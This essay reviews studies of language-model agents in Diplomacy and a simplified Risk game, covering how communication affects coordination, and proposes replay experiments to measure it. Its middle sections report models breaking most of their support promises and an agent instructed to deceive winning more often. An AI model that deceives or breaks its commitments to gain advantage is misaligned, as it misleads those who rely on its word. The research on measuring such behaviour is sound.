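High welfare among copies is also ambiguous, because players can achieve it just by being peaceful. To find the highest possible welfare, Mukobi and colleagues wrote a program that needs no messages because every copy uses the same preset division of the centres. Two such programs with different divisions would compete for some of the same centres. The GPT-4 agents exchanged messages but hardly bargained. In one game, Austria and Turkey both wanted Bulgaria, and Austria simply gave way.

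Mukobi and colleagues also ran games without messages. Welfare was clearly lower, but the agents gave valid orders about as often, so they hadn't just lost track of the game. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* reports a similar test in which seven copies of a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, played four-year games. Copies that could talk earned more than both silent copies and copies that exchanged random messages, so the content of the messages mattered.

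The same experiments suggest that welfare can hide failures to coordinate. The researchers split the players into two language groups and had various programs translate between them. Welfare stayed fairly stable, while the numbers of failed orders and contested provinces varied more. These counts are also crude because they include bounces that a player may have wanted.

### Any language model, standard rules

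The software described in *Democratizing Diplomacy* lets general-purpose language models play full press without special training. In its main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The players had three rounds of private or public messages before each set of orders, and games ended by 1925. France's score was

$$Y + C + B$$

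where $Y$ is the last year in which France was still alive, counted from 1900, $C$ is its number of centres, and $B$ is the number of years left if it won early. A France that survives to 1925 with ten centres gets 35, and one that wins in 1915 with 18 gets $25 + 18 + 10 = 53$. OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2 and Mistral-Small 31.1.

These scores reward survival and conquest however a player achieves them, and the opponents were weak. Instructions alone could also make a large difference. When the researchers told Devstral-Small, in the strongest terms, to attack instead of holding, its wins as France rose from three games in ten to nine.

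The most relevant experiment repeated the test without messages for two models. In full press, where players can exchange messages, o3 beat Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, by only 0.65 points, but in no-press it won by 3.1. The researchers suggest that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to attack its allies when it could talk. If so, being able to talk can reduce a player's advantage while making it a better partner. Only the no-press lead was statistically significant ($p$ = 0.021, against 0.79 with messages), but this doesn't establish that the two leads differ. The difference between them is about 2.5 points, which is smaller than its standard error as estimated from the $p$-values.

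The researchers also checked whether four models kept their promises, using eight games for each model and GPT-4o as the judge. The models broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another power's units, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Some of the broken support promises may have been failures to write a valid order rather than betrayals, since the researchers also found that language models often gave invalid support orders. A promise to stay neutral is much easier to keep, because a player can often do so by doing nothing.

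### Less tactics, more talking

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu et al., 2026) introduces a game that demands less tactical reasoning than Diplomacy. It is a simplified version of Risk, with four players and 12 territories. Each player has a secret goal of controlling two of the map's four regions and sees only the territories they own or border on. Players take turns, and on each turn a player may start one private conversation of up to eight messages and send up to two troops to another player's territory. Deals aren't binding.

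In one experiment, one language-model agent was barred from negotiating while the other three negotiated as usual. Over 162 starting positions, the barred agent's win rate fell from 22.2% to 12.3% ($p$ = 0.013). An agent told to deal with only one partner won 16.7% of the time, but that drop could be due to chance ($p$ = 0.10). The first result is good evidence that being left out of negotiations hurts a player. It doesn't show how well the players would coordinate if nobody could talk, because the other three could still make deals, including deals against the excluded agent.

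A higher win rate in this game doesn't necessarily mean better coordination, either. Telling an agent to deceive the others raised its win rate to 32.7%, and telling it to drive harder bargains raised it to 30.9%. People won 41.5% of 82 games, each played against three models, while the models averaged 22.0% from the same positions. Yet people promised other players much less support (0.06 promises per deal, compared with 0.38 for the models), and they seem to have won partly by conceding less.

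The simpler rules also remove much of Diplomacy's difficulty. Troops sent to an ally arrive at once and are useful whatever the ally does next, whereas a support order in Diplomacy is wasted if it names the wrong move. The game therefore tests how players choose partners and bargain, but hardly tests whether they can match simultaneous orders.

### Seven states on a Chinese map

*Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chan, 2026) kept simultaneous orders but moved the game to China's Warring States period. Seven states compete on a map of 46 territories, 27 of them supply centres. A state wins by taking 14 centres or by having the most after 20 rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 played every state, with a different character for each. Standard Diplomacy openings don't apply to this map, so the players can't copy them. But the players could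 send messages in every game, so the experiment can't show how well they would coordinate without communication.

Chan studied what happens when one state, Han, consults an oracle such as the I Ching before giving orders. In the 11 games without an oracle, 3.9% of Han's orders supported another state's unit and 6.6% supported its own. More than a third of its support orders therefore went to others, compared with 14.4% for people in full press. But Han gave only about nine such orders out of 228, and it starts with just two armies, so it has few chances to support itself. Chan didn't count how many of these supports were effective.

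Depending on the version of the experiment, about 76% to 91% of Han's messages proposed peace or an alliance, and Han kept at least 96% of its promises of peace. It did very well as a partner on both measures, even though it rarely used its strength to support another state.

The game results are weak evidence about coordination. The same model played all seven states, yet Yan won seven of the 11 games played without an oracle, and Han won none. The states had different starting positions and characters. Each also carried written lessons from one game to the next, so the games were not independent, and an early accident could have shaped later ones.

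### The missing comparison

One could separate coordination from tactical skill by having the same agents play the same positions with no communication channel, with fixed proposals, and with free talk. In each version, the agents would play with both familiar partners, such as copies of themselves, and unfamiliar partners of similar strength.

Varying the partners matters because players can coordinate through either a communication channel or a shared habit. Suppose copies of a program always let the power with fewer centres attack Munich, while half of the strangers it meets follow the opposite rule. Without communication, the program always coordinates with its copies but coordinates with strangers only half the time. If exchanging fixed proposals lets every pair coordinate, the channel doubles the program's success rate with strangers but doesn't change its rate with copies, so a researcher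 who tested only copies would wrongly conclude that the channel was useless.

Nobody appears to have published this comparison, but several studies contain parts of it. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of language models cooperated 59% of the time without communication and 92% of the time with it, though Alibaba's Qwen reached only 62% with full communication. Separate experiments varied the mix of models, but all the models in them could communicate. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) compares ordinary language, numerical messages and silence in small two-player games. Ordinary language led to more cooperation in some repeated games, but the partners differed in their assigned personalities, not in how familiar they were.

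| Study | Channels | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | None, two kinds of contract | Programs with the same networks |
| *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* | None, random messages, free talk | Copies |
| *Democratizing Diplomacy* | None, free talk | Six copies of one weaker model |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Free talk, with one agent silenced in some games | A mixture of six models |
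| *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* | None to full communication | Mixed groups only in separate experiments |

The full comparison would need a control version with random messages, to show whether any extra text changes how the agents play. The agents should also use the same method to choose orders in all versions, as the entrants in the 2017 negotiation contest did. Otherwise, a language model might play worse simply because it has more to read.

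One could measure matching directly by replaying single turns. In a silent replay from a fixed position, Austria and Italy choose independently, so any matches come from habits they already had. When they can communicate, one can compare their actual match rate with the rate from pairing Austria's orders in one replay with Italy's in another. Suppose Austria attacks Munich in 70% of replays and Italy orders support in 70%. Shuffled pairs would match 58% of the time. If the real pairs match 90% of the time, the extra 32 points come from what the two players told each other.

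This comparison needn't be expensive. *Democratizing Diplomacy* replays important turns, using about one eightieth of the computation of full games, and reports running 120 replays for less than $10. With 120 replays for each combination of channel and partner, the difference between two match rates would have a standard error of at most 6.5 percentage points, so a gap of 15 points would be fairly clear. But players can't return a favour or punish a broken promise within a single turn, so the comparison would also need full games, and many more of them than replays to offset the role of luck.
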